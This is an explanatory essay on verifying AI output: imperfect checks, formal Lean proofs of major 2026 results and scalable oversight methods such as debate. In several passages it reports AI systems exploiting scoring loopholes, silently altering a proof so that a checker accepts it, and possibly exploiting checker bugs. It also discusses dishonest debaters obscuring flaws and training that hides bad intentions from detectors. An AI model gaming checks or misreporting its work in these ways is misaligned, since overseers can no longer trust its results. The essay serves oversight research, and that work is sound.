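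Christiano also argued that hidden flaws are easy to confirm once someone has found them. Finding a security hole in a large program is hard, but judging a specific claim that one exists is usually much easier. He looked at entries in a contest for code that appears innocent but does something malicious, and found that laypeople could recognise the trick fairly quickly when someone pointed it out. In *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, Jan Leike makes the same argument about bugs.

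Another commenter objected that a delegator could keep confirming and fixing flaws this way without ever knowing that none were left. This resembles the problem with the list of numbers, where one selection is enough to prove that the answer is yes, but proving that it is no means ruling out every selection. Help in finding flaws reduces the risk by an amount that depends on how good the search is, but someone still has to judge when to stop looking.

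### A Rubik's Cube program that also transmits

Yudkowsky called a version of this problem "X-and-only-X" in the critique that MIRI published in 2018. Suppose a developer trains an AI system to write a program that solves a Rubik's Cube. Solving the cube is X, and X is easy to check. The developer can run the program on a thousand scrambled cubes, count its moves, and use the result as a score in training.

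But the program might also use the computer's memory in a pattern that makes the circuits give off mobile-phone signals. A program with this side effect, Y, can solve cubes just as well as one without it. The developer wants a program that does only X, but no test on cubes can establish this, and Y could be any of countless side effects nobody has thought of. Yudkowsky expected this to put careful developers at a disadvantage, because they have to solve new problems first, while a team that cares only about X can train on the score straight away. He thought difficulties of this kind might together add two years to a project.

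Christiano agreed that the problem was real. His answer has the same two steps he relied on to keep an inexact imitation safe. The first is oversight by a more capable, amplified system that can see some of the weaker system's reasoning. For example, the weaker system might share part of its neural network with a second model that explains its actions. With the cube program, the overseer would look for evidence of why the system chose such an odd pattern of memory use.

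The second step is to search for the situations where the system would behave worst, since it might behave well in every case the overseer sees. Failing that, Christiano wanted a proof that the system would not do harm, or enough understanding of its internal workings to see why it would not.

Christiano accepts that testing the program's output is not enough, and proposes also inspecting the system that wrote it. His answer therefore depends on whether many limited workers can together outperform the system they are checking.

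### When most proposals are unsound

Even a check that covers every property that matters will sometimes make mistakes, and a low error rate can still leave a delegator with mostly bad work. Suppose an AI system proposes 10,000 designs, of which 100 are sound, and a checker passes every sound design but also 5% of the unsound ones. It then accepts 100 sound designs and 495 unsound ones. Although the checker judged about 95% of all the designs correctly, only about 17% of the designs it accepted are sound.

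The result depends heavily on how often the system gets things right before any checking. The same checker gives very different results for different makers:

| Share of proposals that are sound | Share of accepted proposals that are sound |
|---|---|
| 50% | 95% |
| 10% | 69% |
| 1% | 17% |
| 0.1% | 2% |

A pass is therefore weaker evidence that a proposal is sound when the task is harder, because the system produces fewer sound proposals. Passing a second check with the same error rates would raise the 17% to about 80% if the two checkers' mistakes were independent. If the second checker missed the same flaws as the first, the figure would stay at 17%.

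Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, found a similar pattern in programming. They had language models attempt simple programming problems many times, kept the programs that passed the standard tests, and ran those through a much more thorough set. The programs from weaker models failed the thorough tests more often than those from stronger models. In many cases, a weak model with unlimited attempts would still have been less reliable than a strong model with one. The models in the experiment are now old, but the same arithmetic applies to any imperfect check, whoever or whatever does the work.

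### Sixty attempts at the same check

Now suppose that a system has no sound design and submits 60 unsound ones. The checker has a 95% chance of rejecting each one. If its errors are independent, the chance that it rejects all 60 is 0.95⁶⁰, or about 5%, so the chance that at least one unsound design passes is about 95%, even though the check is no worse than before.

Independence between attempts matters here, as it did with voting. If all 60 designs have the same flaw and the checker always recognises it, none will pass. But a system that learns from each rejection may need far fewer than 60 attempts.

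Optimisation pressure means selecting work, or training the system that produces it, according to how well the work does on a check. It favours errors that the check misses, because the check removes the others. It requires no intention to deceive. A programmer who keeps changing a program until the tests pass applies optimisation pressure, and so does a company that generates a hundred designs and builds the one with the best score.

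Training applies more pressure than selecting among a system's outputs, because it also changes the system that produces them. The system can therefore learn to make the errors that its trainers overlook. MIRI warns of a related problem with tools that detect bad intentions in an AI system's internal states. Training a system against such a tool partly improves its thoughts and partly makes the bad ones harder to detect.

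More attempts do not make an accepted design more trustworthy. In the example where 1 design in 100 is sound, a system that keeps trying until a design passes will deliver a sound one 17% of the time, however long it runs. If an unsound design does as much harm as a sound one does good, the delegator would be better off not asking for a design.

Stroebl and colleagues measured this effect by giving each correct program a value of 1 and each wrong program that passed the tests a penalty of up to 8. Even with no penalty for computing, the best number of attempts was often under 10, and it could be zero for a weak model. Problems that take many attempts tend to be hard, and a program that passes the tests on a hard problem is more likely to be wrong.

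The same pressure is very useful when the check is accurate. Wei describes AlphaEvolve as a clever form of guessing and checking, and argues that AI systems will solve every task that is solvable and easy to verify. On this view, the quality of the check limits what AI systems can solve. Tao and his colleagues encountered this limit when AlphaEvolve exploited loopholes in their scoring programs.

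### What makes checking easy

According to Wei, a task is easy to train an AI system on when people agree on what a good solution is, can check one in seconds, can check many at once, and can rank solutions by quality, and when the result of a check closely follows the quality of the solution. A delegator who has to rely on a single piece of work has somewhat different needs, and can check it most easily when the specification is complete, trials take few resources, failures are reversible and flaws show early.

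If the specification is complete, work that passes the check is right. For factors, the specification takes one line. For other work, people can sometimes do the hard part in advance. Wei notes that an answer key makes a mathematics problem trivial to mark, and thorough tests make a program quick to check. Delegators can also change the task to one that is easier to specify. For example, many websites accept posts in a simpler format instead of HTML, the code for web pages, because it is hard to verify that HTML is harmless.

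When work is easy to test, people can judge it without understanding it, as the reader from the thirteenth century could have done with a working air conditioner. But some proposals are hard to test. Wei's example is a diet of only bison and broccoli, which takes a moment to suggest but would take years to test on a general population.

A delegator can rely on an imperfect check if failures are reversible. In the earlier example, a delegator who could safely try all 595 accepted designs would end up with 100 sound ones. If the delegator could build only one design and could not undo the result, the chance of getting a sound one would be 17%.

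Reversibility helps only if people discover the flaw while they can still undo the damage. Around 1930, manufacturers began to use chlorofluorocarbons in refrigerators because, unlike earlier refrigerants, they were neither very poisonous nor flammable. Anyone could check that the new refrigerants kept food cold. Chemists did not work out until 1974 that these gases could destroy the ozone layer, and by then people had been releasing them into the air for more than forty years.

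## What is a proof worth that people cannot follow?

Mathematics comes closer than most fields to having complete specifications and reliable checks. People can often state exactly what a proof must establish, and a computer can confirm every step, even if no person can follow the whole argument. In the autumn of 2026, AI systems produced proofs of this kind for some of the most famous open problems. Mathematicians are confident that the main theorems are true, but they have so far learned little from the proofs.

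### How a proof assistant works

A proof assistant is a program for writing and checking formal proofs. Most of the recent results used Lean, which is also the name of the program's language. A Lean file contains definitions, statements and proofs. In a short example from his slides, Leonardo de Moura, who created Lean, defines a whole number *n* as odd if *n* = 2*k* + 1 for some whole number *k*, and then states that the square of an odd number is odd. Multiplying out (2*k* + 1)² proves this, because the result can be written as 2(2*k*² + 2*k*) + 1, which has the form that the definition requires.

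Lean's kernel, a small program, checks each step of a proof against fixed rules of logic. It accepts the proof only if everything follows from the definitions, theorems it has already checked, and a few axioms, which Lean assumes without proof. For example, one axiom lets a proof pick a member from any nonempty collection without saying how. Authors can mark an unfinished step with the word "sorry", but a complete proof must not depend on any such step. Most authors also build on Mathlib, a shared library of definitions and theorems.

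Lean's kernel checks the proof against the formal statement, but it can't check whether that statement matches what the author meant. Suppose someone copying de Moura's definition of an odd number, *n* = 2*k* + 1, leaves out the 2 and writes *n* = *k* + 1. Every whole number from 1 upwards then counts as "odd", including 4. The theorem that the square of an odd number is odd is still true, because (*k* + 1)² equals (*k*² + 2*k*) + 1, and Lean would accept a proof of it. But the theorem now means only that the square of a positive whole number is positive.

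A reader would spot this mistake quickly, but a long file may depend on hundreds of definitions. In *MENTA v6*, a post on a forum for Lean users, González (2025) announced a complete formal proof that a certain condition was equivalent to the Riemann hypothesis, "verified without sorry". The hypothesis is about the zeta function, and five minutes later a reader quoted a line from the code that labelled part of it a stub, or placeholder, for that function. Proving a theorem about a placeholder does not establish anything about the real function.

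### Earlier proofs that nobody could check by hand

Mathematicians faced proofs too long to check by hand well before current AI. In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved the four-colour theorem, which says that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that neighbouring regions differ. They reduced the problem to nearly 2,000 arrangements of regions and used a computer to check them. Many mathematicians were uneasy about relying on a calculation that no person could repeat. Georges Gonthier later checked the whole proof, including the calculation, in a proof assistant called Coq, and published an account in 2008.

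In 1998 Thomas Hales announced a proof of the Kepler conjecture, which states that no arrangement of equal balls fills more of space than the way greengrocers stack oranges. The proof combined hundreds of pages of text with a large computer calculation. After years of work, a panel of referees reported that they were 99% certain it was correct but could not check all of it. Hales then led a project, finished in 2014, to formalise the proof.

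Appel, Haken and Hales understood how their proofs worked but needed a computer because there were too many cases to check by hand. Peter Scholze, a Fields medalist, had instead written a proof so convoluted that he was not sure it was right. According to Quanta Magazine (2021), he asked Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London whether Lean could check it. Johan Commelin led a team that did so and found only minor errors. The Lean project's slides (2026) describe the team as verifying and even simplifying the proof without fully understanding it, using Lean as a guide.

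Formalising one page of an undergraduate textbook took a person about 40 hours, according to a 2005 estimate quoted in *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about* (Cook, 2026). AI systems have since removed most of this labour. In August 2026 a team of Claude agents began to formalise the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, and finished in eleven days. Anthropic reports that people wrote no mathematics for it beyond the one-line statement of the theorem. The result was 13 million lines of code, according to The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it*. Buzzard, who had a five-year grant to formalise the same theorem, said we learn nothing about mathematics from the result. Mathematicians had already accepted Andrew Wiles's proof in the 1990s.

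### The Navier–Stokes proof

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids such as air and water move. For about 90 years, nobody knew whether a smooth flow in three dimensions always stays smooth, or whether its speed can grow without limit somewhere in a finite time. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute made this one of its seven Millennium Prize Problems, each worth $1 million.

On 8 September 2026 OpenAI announced that an unreleased model had found a case where the Navier–Stokes equations break down. According to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), the company asked some groups of AI agents to prove that flows stay smooth and others to find a breakdown. Nearly 100 agents first took about 50 hours to solve a related problem about fluids without viscosity. OpenAI then moved agents from other problems to Navier–Stokes, gave them this solution, and shared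 each group's most useful ideas with the others. The successful group had about 10,000 agents working at once and finished 88 hours after the first agents had started. GPT-6 Astra spent another 17 hours formalising and verifying the result in Lean.

Cook estimated that people would have needed 132,800 hours to formalise the 166-page paper. He guessed that a page of research takes 20 times as much effort as a textbook page, but even at the textbook rate, one person would need more than three years. The search would have cost $6 million to $10 million at OpenAI's public prices, according to NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026). OpenAI's account includes no comparison with a single agent on the same budget, so readers cannot tell from it how much dividing the work contributed.

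The solution is a vortex that spirals inwards, becoming longer and thinner as it speeds up, while its total energy stays finite. The fluid starts at rest and a smooth outside force drives it. One version of the prize problem allows such a force, so the proof answers the official question, but it leaves open whether a fluid can break down without one. Howlett (2026), in *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy*, attributes the approach to the mathematicians Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University alleged that OpenAI had learned that he and Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, were using this approach. OpenAI denied that their work had influenced its own.

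Mathematicians soon came to believe the result, largely because the Lean code compiled as expected. They had much more trouble understanding the paper. Javier Gómez-Serrano of Brown University told NPR that it does not explain which parts are important, which are routine or how the ideas fit together. He thought it could help the field after serious rewriting. James Maynard of the University of Oxford said it had been very difficult to get any human understanding from it.

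### A checked proof and a different paper

The Lean check does not guarantee the argument in the paper. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, compared parts of the paper with the Lean code and found different arguments. One step in the paper puts a limit on the size of a function and its derivatives (rates of change), using four more derivatives of another function. The closest theorem in the code needs five more, so it is weaker. Elsewhere, the code limits the effect of pressure with a different formula, derived by a different method.

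Bastounis and colleagues do not dispute the final theorem or claim that the written proof is wrong. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026), a reprint from The Economist, reports that Hansen thinks the Lean code contains a solution. OpenAI said that its models may have come up with two distinct proofs.

They also give a simpler example of a translation going wrong. They asked a chatbot to turn a faulty proof into Lean code. The proof was meant to show that *x*³ − *x*² − *x* + 1 is never negative when *x* is at least −1, but it began by wrongly factorising the expression as (*x* − 1)(*x* + 1)², which gives −1 instead of 1 at *x* = 0. The chatbot used the correct factors, (*x* − 1)²(*x* + 1), without saying so, and produced code that Lean accepted. Someone who knew only that the "translation" had passed might conclude that the faulty proof was sound.

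Optimisation pressure can lead an AI system to write a formal proof that differs from the paper it is translating. The system revises its code until Lean accepts it, but Lean does not compare the code with the paper. If the paper contains a mistake, the system can succeed only by finding another argument. Bastounis and colleagues argue that resolving every ambiguity in mathematical writing is harder than deciding whether programs halt. That rules out a program that always translates faithfully, but people can still compare a particular paper with its code. Bastounis and colleagues did this and found it delicate and very time-consuming.

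The mismatch between the written proof and the Lean proof makes no difference to someone who only wants to know whether the theorem is true, but it matters to a mathematician who studies the paper to learn the method. The Lean check does not show that any particular step in the paper is correct. Bastounis and colleagues therefore recommend that written proofs by AI systems go through the same peer review as other proofs.

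### Seven hundred manuscripts at once

On 6 October OpenAI released 722 manuscripts about 372 problems. The next day it withdrew three of them because of a sign error, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). The error invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two depended on. Melissa Lee, a mathematician at Monash University whose article ACS (2026) republished, writes that OpenAI also amended several other manuscripts because of mistakes that invalidated their results.

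When Lee wrote, OpenAI claimed to have formalised 300 of the main results. For the rest, readers had to look for mistakes themselves, including sign errors, which a proof assistant is good at catching. One of Lee's senior colleagues tried to read the solution to one of his favourite problems and told her that if he had received it as a journal editor, he would have put it straight in the bin. Even at one manuscript a week, an expert would need about 14 years to review all 722.

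Mathematicians had already objected to the way AI companies publish results. NPR reports that 25 Fields Medallists signed a statement on 11 September criticising "misaligned goals" between the companies and mathematicians. Ten days later, OpenAI announced an independent group of mathematicians to advise it on reviewing and releasing results, though not on how fast it pursues new ones. The company said it had drawn on the group's recommendations for the October release. At a Royal Society meeting on 29 October, many mathematicians still complained of almost impenetrable papers and of results whose details the companies kept secret. At the same meeting, Buzzard said the companies were doing only one part of the job.

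### What does it mean for Yang–Mills theory to exist?

The complaint about secrecy mainly concerned a result OpenAI had announced three days before the meeting. Physicists use Yang–Mills theory to describe three of the four known forces, and its predictions match experiments extremely well. To solve one of the Millennium Prize Problems, mathematicians must prove that the theory exists, meaning it is a consistent mathematical object and not just a successful recipe for calculation. They must also prove that it has a mass gap, which roughly means that it predicts no massless particles. OpenAI claimed to have proved existence but not the mass gap.

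According to *Secret Unified Physics Slop* (2026), a critical blog post that quotes the announcement, a model wrote a proof by 9 September and OpenAI finished formalising it on 16 October. The post adds that OpenAI then gave the 1,147-page text to a committee of five physicists led by David Gross and released neither the text nor the code, and that the mathematicians' advisory group called for immediate publication.

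On 10 November the committee declared itself satisfied and published about a million lines of Lean code. Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* reports that the physicists had checked that the formal statement corresponded to the problem, but that they "do not claim to fully understand" the written proof. *The Shepherds Release the Flock*, a later post on the same blog, reports that they later released the text too, after "a good deal of controversy". The committee had thought it had a duty to check such an important claim before distributing it. That would have been a good reason to delay the announcement, but OpenAI had already made it, so for two weeks outsiders had a claim they could neither confirm nor refute.

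The remaining dispute is about the specification. The official description of the problem, by Arthur Jaffe and Edward Witten, excludes "weak existence" unless other techniques also establish properties of the theory. A weak existence proof shows that a series of approximations must have a limit, without establishing what the limit is like. For example, any endless list of numbers between 0 and 1 contains a selection that gets closer and closer to a single value, but knowing this is not enough to find the value. *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt*, from the same blog, argues that OpenAI proved exactly the type of existence that the official description excludes.

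The committee, which includes Jaffe himself, disagreed and judged that the proof does establish existence. Witten called it a "very important milestone", though he guessed that a proof of the mass gap is still far off. Lean cannot settle the dispute, because both sides could accept the formal theorem as true and still disagree about whether it answers the question. OpenAI's further claims, about theories with matter particles such as quarks, are less certain, because *The Shepherds Release the Flock* describes the committee's assessments of them as highly incomplete.

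### The Riemann hypothesis

The zeta function takes a complex number and returns another. The inputs for which it returns 0, called its zeros, determine how the prime numbers are distributed. In 1859 Bernhard Riemann conjectured that every zero either is a negative even number or has a real part of exactly ½. On 20 November 2026 Alpöge released a 17-million-line Lean proof that he had developed with Claude.

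The Anthropic mathematician who claimed that he and Claude had proved the Riemann Hypothesis published no version of the proof for people to read. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis* reports that he built on a 1969 proof of a similar statement in a simpler setting, and that Claude worked out crucial steps. He admitted that he was not yet an expert in those steps, and that his account of them, taken from a machine-written summary, "might make zero sense". The same article mentions a machine-generated draft of more than 250,000 pages. However, International Business Times reports that he later apologised for a joke about that figure, so the length of any written version is uncertain.

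The code was nevertheless easy to check. A day after the release, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified both the statement and the proof. The statement was already in Mathlib, and experts in Lean and number theory had examined it. Loeffler and Stoll had described their formal version more than a year earlier in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025), so nobody could have adjusted it to suit this proof. Two independent programs confirmed that Alpöge's theorem was the same statement as the one in Mathlib.

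Dozens of people compiled the code without errors. Sutherland's *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) records that the proof used only Lean's three standard axioms, and that one independent checker checked all of it in under 28 minutes. A person reading one line per second, day and night, would need more than six months to read it. Sutherland ran his checks with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, but the checkers are ordinary programs that give the same answer whoever runs them, and other people ran them too.

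Independent checkers are useful because the kernel can contain bugs. Breitner (2026) recalls in *Riemann con leche* that AI models became very good at finding such bugs that year, and that some people wondered whether an AI system might exploit one instead of finding a real proof. He has not seen any system try this without being asked. His own checker, one of those that accepted the Riemann proof, comes with a formal proof that it never accepts a false theorem, provided ordinary set theory is consistent. The communities also ran the checks on an exported copy that could not execute code, in case the original files contained something malicious.

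Few long proofs have been checked so thoroughly, but on 22 November the Clay Institute's website still listed the Riemann hypothesis as unsolved, according to unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026). The institute's prize rules require publication, at least a two-year wait and general acceptance by mathematicians. Its president, Martin Bridson, has said that the rules date from before AI, and the institute has not decided whether to award the prize. Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo has drafted an explanation of the method, but Maynard observed that no person yet fully understands the proof.

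### Certainty, understanding and further use

A proof can make people certain that a theorem is true, help them understand why, and give them something to use in further work. Delegation has made the Riemann hypothesis more certain than human referees could have. It has done the same for the Navier–Stokes theorem, though not for the paper about it. Many of the October manuscripts offer much less certainty because they have no formal proof, so their readers depend on the usual slow review.

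Delegation has produced much less understanding. AI systems can produce proofs that people learn from, and researchers quickly reused the main technique of the unit distance proof. But the autumn's proofs are longer, worse written and only a few months old. Other AI systems may help to explain them. Within hours of the release of the Yang–Mills code, people were using AI agents to write their own explanations of it. But as Bastounis and colleagues point out, someone then has to check that the explanation matches the code, which is the original translation problem in reverse.

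How much people need to understand a proof depends partly on what they want to do with the result. A mathematician can use a theorem in another argument without knowing how anyone proved it. Mathematicians have proved many results by assuming the generalised Riemann hypothesis. For example, Gary Miller's 1976 test for prime numbers was certain to be both fast and correct only under this assumption. Alpöge's proof covers one important version of the hypothesis, so all results that need only that version now hold unconditionally, even though nobody can yet explain why.

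Buckmaster told NPR that deeper insight into Navier–Stokes would probably give mathematicians new tools for complicated flows, and in turn better models of turbulence. Merely knowing that the equations can break down does not supply those tools. According to 72news.ru, Ana Caraiani of Imperial College London told the Financial Times that mathematics has never been only about proving results, and that it is crucial to know why something is true.

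People are already using some results they have neither understood nor checked. The number theorist Dongryul Kim told the same newspaper that an October proof by OpenAI, of a special case of the Hodge conjecture, had spared him several technical difficulties. He said he did not know whether anyone understood the proof yet, and nobody had verified it. If the proof is wrong, work that relies on it will need repair, just as one sign error invalidated two other manuscripts.

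### What carries over to engineering

The same methods can verify computer programs, whose behaviour people can describe mathematically. In other slides, de Moura describes how an AI system translated zlib, a widely used program for compressing files, into Lean and proved that compressing and then decompressing any file smaller than one gigabyte gives back exactly the original.

This guarantee is valuable because the theorem covers every file, while a test can try only some. But a program that left every file unchanged would also satisfy the theorem, which does not require the compressed file to be smaller or the program to finish in a reasonable time. The translated program also passed zlib's ordinary tests. For a program that nobody had used before, somebody would first have to think of the missing requirements.

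Designs for physical objects add another difficulty, because the specification has to describe the world correctly. An AI system might prove that a bridge will stand as long as each of its beams can carry ten tonnes. If a supplier delivers a beam that can carry only eight, the proof is still valid but the bridge may fall. A formal proof can still save engineers a lot of work, since they can test the beams and the expected loads instead of rechecking the whole calculation. But it doesn't show whether they have listed everything that could bring the bridge down.

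The Navier–Stokes theorem illustrates the gap between a model and the world. It shows that the equations can predict unlimited speed, but no real fluid can move infinitely fast. OpenAI notes that the equations would have stopped describing the fluid by then, and one would have to track its individual particles. An aircraft designer still needs a wind tunnel to find out whether the equations are accurate for a particular wing.

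Engineers also need to understand a design because the conditions around a machine can change, and somebody has to recognise when the design's assumptions no longer hold. Mathematicians do not need understanding for this reason, since a theorem remains true. Thompson could not explain how his evolved circuit worked, so he had to try different conditions to find out which ones would make it fail.

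## Can AI systems help people check AI work?

Most engineering designs, research papers and safety assessments have no formal statement that a proof assistant could check, so people still have to judge them. Scalable oversight methods help people judge work by systems more capable than they are, usually by using other AI systems. The assisting systems can be wrong too, so these methods are useful only if a person can check the help more easily than the work itself.

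### Critics and assistants

The simplest method is to have an AI system write a critique listing the flaws it finds in a piece of work, and have a person decide which are real. This relies on a flaw being easier to confirm than to find, the point Christiano and Leike made about bugs and security holes. The critic also has to find the flaws that matter, because a person given a list is unlikely to search for others.

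*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) had 45 scientists rate individual criticisms that human and AI reviewers made of papers from Nature and related journals. The top-rated human reviewers' criticisms were correct 92.3% of the time. Three AI reviewers scored 6 to 10 percentage points lower, but the issues they raised were more significant. The scientists rated 60.0% of GPT-5.2's criticisms positively in every respect, compared with 48.2% for the top-rated human reviewers. Someone still has to identify the 14% to 18% of AI criticisms that are wrong, which may take an expert.

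In 2024 OpenAI trained a model called CriticGPT to point out bugs in code. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) reports that CriticGPT outperformed individual people, but that people working with it did no better than CriticGPT alone.

Jan Leike and colleagues proposed a more elaborate method, recursive reward modelling, in 2018. A reward model learns to predict how people would rate a piece of work, and developers use its predictions to train another system. People begin by rating work they can judge unaided. Systems trained on these ratings then help them rate harder work, the new ratings train another reward model, and so on. Suppose an AI system writes a thousand-page history of a war. One assistant could check that the cited documents exist, and another could look for chapters that contradict each other. A person who had already rated the assistants on those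 narrower jobs would then rate the book, partly from their reports.

Recursive reward modelling applies decomposition to checking, so it assumes that people can divide the judgement of a piece of work into parts that are easier to judge than the whole. It also assumes that errors do not build up. If the first assistant has learned to accept documents that exist but do not support the text, every later rating that relies on it will have the same fault. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) considers it premature to rank this method against debate, the other main proposal, for AI agents in practical use. (Weak-to-strong generalisation, the hope that a strong model will learn more from a weak supervisor than the supervisor knows, is a separate approach.)

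### A debate about one clause

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposes training two AI systems to win debates in front of a human judge. Both systems answer the same question, then take turns making short statements. The winner is the system that the judge decides gave the most true and useful information.

Suppose a tenant has a 400-page lease and wants to know whether her landlord can raise the rent twice in one year. One AI system, Alice, answers no, because clause 14 allows only one increase a year. The other, Bob, answers yes, because clause 212 allows a second increase after renovations. Alice replies that clause 212 applies only to shops, and Bob replies that it applies to all premises. They now disagree only about the wording of clause 212, so the tenant reads it, sees that it covers "all premises", and declares Bob the winner.

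She has read one paragraph of a very long document. She trusts the result because if some other clause cancelled clause 212, Alice would have won by citing it. The debate followed only one of a great many lines of argument, but two strong opponents chose it. Irving and colleagues compare this to Go, where an amateur cannot evaluate a professional's moves but can see who won the game. They add that a debate should end when one side has nothing left that could change the judge's mind, not just when the judge feels sure.

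Debate depends on what Irving and colleagues call their central claim, that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". They say that whether this holds in a particular setting is an empirical question. The tenant also needs to see the real lease, since a debater could misquote it. She needs Alice and Bob to compete instead of cooperating against her, and at least one of them must know the lease well enough, because if both overlook a clause that cancels clause 212, she will be confident in a wrong answer.

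Language models in 2018 were too weak to debate in text, so Irving and colleagues tested debate on images of handwritten digits. The judge was an image classifier that saw only a few pixels, and the debaters took turns choosing which pixels to reveal. When the judge saw six pixels, debate raised its accuracy from 59.4% to 88.9%.

### What perfect debaters could achieve

Irving and colleagues also proved a theorem about how much a limited judge could learn from debaters who play optimally. The judge is a polynomial-time algorithm, which is quick in the sense used earlier. It can answer questions in P on its own, and questions in NP if it is given a short proof to check. Each further round of claim and counterclaim extends the range of questions it can answer. If the number of rounds can grow as fast as some fixed power of the question's length, the judge can correctly answer any question in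 PSPACE.

PSPACE contains every yes-or-no question that a computer can answer using memory that grows no faster than a fixed power of the question's length, however long the computation takes. It contains all of NP, and most computer scientists believe it is much larger. One example is whether a given player would win a game of Go with a limited number of moves if both sides played perfectly.

Counting prime numbers shows how a weak judge can manage this. There are 25 primes below 100, but suppose Alice claims there are 26. She has to say how many are in each half of the range, and answers 15 below 50 and 11 above. Bob says the 11 is wrong. Alice splits the 11 into 6 below 75 and 5 above, and Bob says the 5 is wrong. After a few more rounds they are arguing only about 91, which Alice says is prime. The judge divides it by 7, gets 13, and Bob wins.

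For the primes below 10³⁰⁰, the same procedure would take about a thousand rounds, because each round halves the range. The judge would only have to add two numbers in each round and test one number at the end. *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) shows that a judge needs to consult very little of the transcript. For any question that an efficient debate can decide, the number of consultations needed grows only with the logarithm of the question's length.

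The theorem suggests that a judge's limits need not restrict what people can learn from more capable systems. But it assumes that Bob always knows which half of the range contains the error. To know this for the primes below 10³⁰⁰, he would have to count them himself, which no real system can do. The theorem also assumes a judge that follows a fixed procedure without mistakes, whereas people have biases that a debater can learn to exploit. Irving and colleagues present the result as an analogy and do not expect practical machine learning to reach all of PSPACE.

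### When neither debater can find the flaw

In 2020 the researcher Beth Barnes described a problem found in experiments with debate. A dishonest debater can make a many-step argument that both sides know contains an error, though neither can say where it is. Researchers call this an obfuscated argument.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) illustrates obfuscation in debate with prime numbers. Suppose Alice claims that a 600-digit number is prime when it is the product of two 300-digit primes. A standard test quickly shows Alice and her opponent, Bob, that the number is not prime, without revealing its factors. Alice divides all the possible factors into ranges and claims that none contains a factor. At least one of these claims is false, but Bob can't say which without factoring the number, which is not practical.

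In this example Bob could show the judge the test result, but most arguments have no such test. Bob may have good reason to doubt a conclusion, perhaps because it contradicts other evidence, while each of the thousand steps leading to it looks right. If he challenges one at random, he has a 1 in 1,000 chance of picking the faulty one. If he says only that there must be a mistake somewhere, a dishonest Bob could say the same about a sound argument of the same length. Because the judge can't tell these two situations apart, it is easier to lie than to refute a lie.

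An earlier protocol avoided the problem by making debaters write out their whole argument in a form people could judge. For a large program, this would mean documenting how and why every piece of the code works. The protocol therefore loses the main advantage of debate, which is that nobody has to write or read the full argument.

### Asking for probabilities instead

Brown-Cohen and colleagues changed Bob's task from finding a false claim to estimating how likely each claim is to be true. In their protocol, called prover–estimator debate, Alice is the prover and divides her claim into a few smaller ones. Bob, the estimator, gives a probability for each. Alice then picks a claim that she thinks he has misjudged and says whether his estimate is too high or too low. She divides that claim in turn, and they continue until they reach one that a person can judge directly. Alice's reward depends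 on how far off Bob's estimates were, and she earns it only if she named the direction of the error correctly.

Suppose one of Alice's ten claims is false and neither debater can tell which. Bob says that exactly one is false, so her conclusion does not follow, and gives each claim a 90% chance of being true. If Alice then picks a true claim, as she probably will, Bob's estimate for it is off by only ten percentage points. If she hides the flaw in the same way in the next round, his error falls to about one point. Alice therefore gains very little from obfuscation. Brown-Cohen and colleagues compare Bob to a code reviewer who may be unable to spot a bug but can often guess where bugs are likely and ask for more tests.

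Brown-Cohen and colleagues proved that for any strategy Alice uses, Bob has a reply that prevents her from profiting, on average, from wrong answers, and that he needs only moderately more computing than she does. But Bob can also defeat a sound argument by casting a little doubt on many of its steps. To protect honest provers, they require arguments to be stable, which means that small changes in the probabilities of the smaller claims must not change the conclusion much.

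More precisely, if each smaller claim has at most a probability *ε* of being wrong, the probability that the conclusion is wrong must be at most *ρ* × *ε*, where *ρ* is fairly small. Suppose 8 out of 12 studies found that a drug works. The conclusion that most studies support the drug fails only if at least two of those eight are wrong. If each has a 1% chance of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a 4% chance of failing, even if the errors tend to occur together, so *ρ* is 4. For a chain of 1,000 steps that must all be right, *ρ* is 1,000, and a 0.1% chance of error in each step could add up to certain failure.

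Prover–estimator debate therefore suits conclusions that rest on many separate pieces of evidence rather than on long chains of reasoning. For example, a long informal argument that a new AI system is safe might not meet the stability condition. If Alice is right but cannot find a stable way to divide her argument, she will lose. The protocol still protects judges against false claims, because that part of the proof does not need stability.

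The guarantees also weaken quickly as debates grow. In the bound on Bob's computation, each additional claim per round multiplies the main term by eight. An honest Alice is sure to come out ahead on average, but if *ρ* is 4 and she divides her claim five levels deep, the guaranteed margin is only 1/4,096 of the largest reward in a round. Nobody knows whether training would respond to such a small margin. The July 2026 version corrects an error in the main theorem of the first preprint, which used a definition of stability that did not work.

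### Early experiments

To test these methods, researchers need tasks that are too hard for the judge but have known answers. Ajeya Cotra suggested in 2021 using tasks on which a model is better than one group of people and worse than another. The weaker group uses the model's help and tries to match the stronger group, whose answers serve as the standard. This is called sandwiching, because the model's ability lies between that of the two groups. Samuel Bowman and colleagues tried it in 2022 by letting people chat with an unreliable language model while they answered difficult exam and reading questions. People with the model's help did better than both the model alone and people without help. The method needs experts who are better than the model, and there are fewer tasks every year on which such experts exist.

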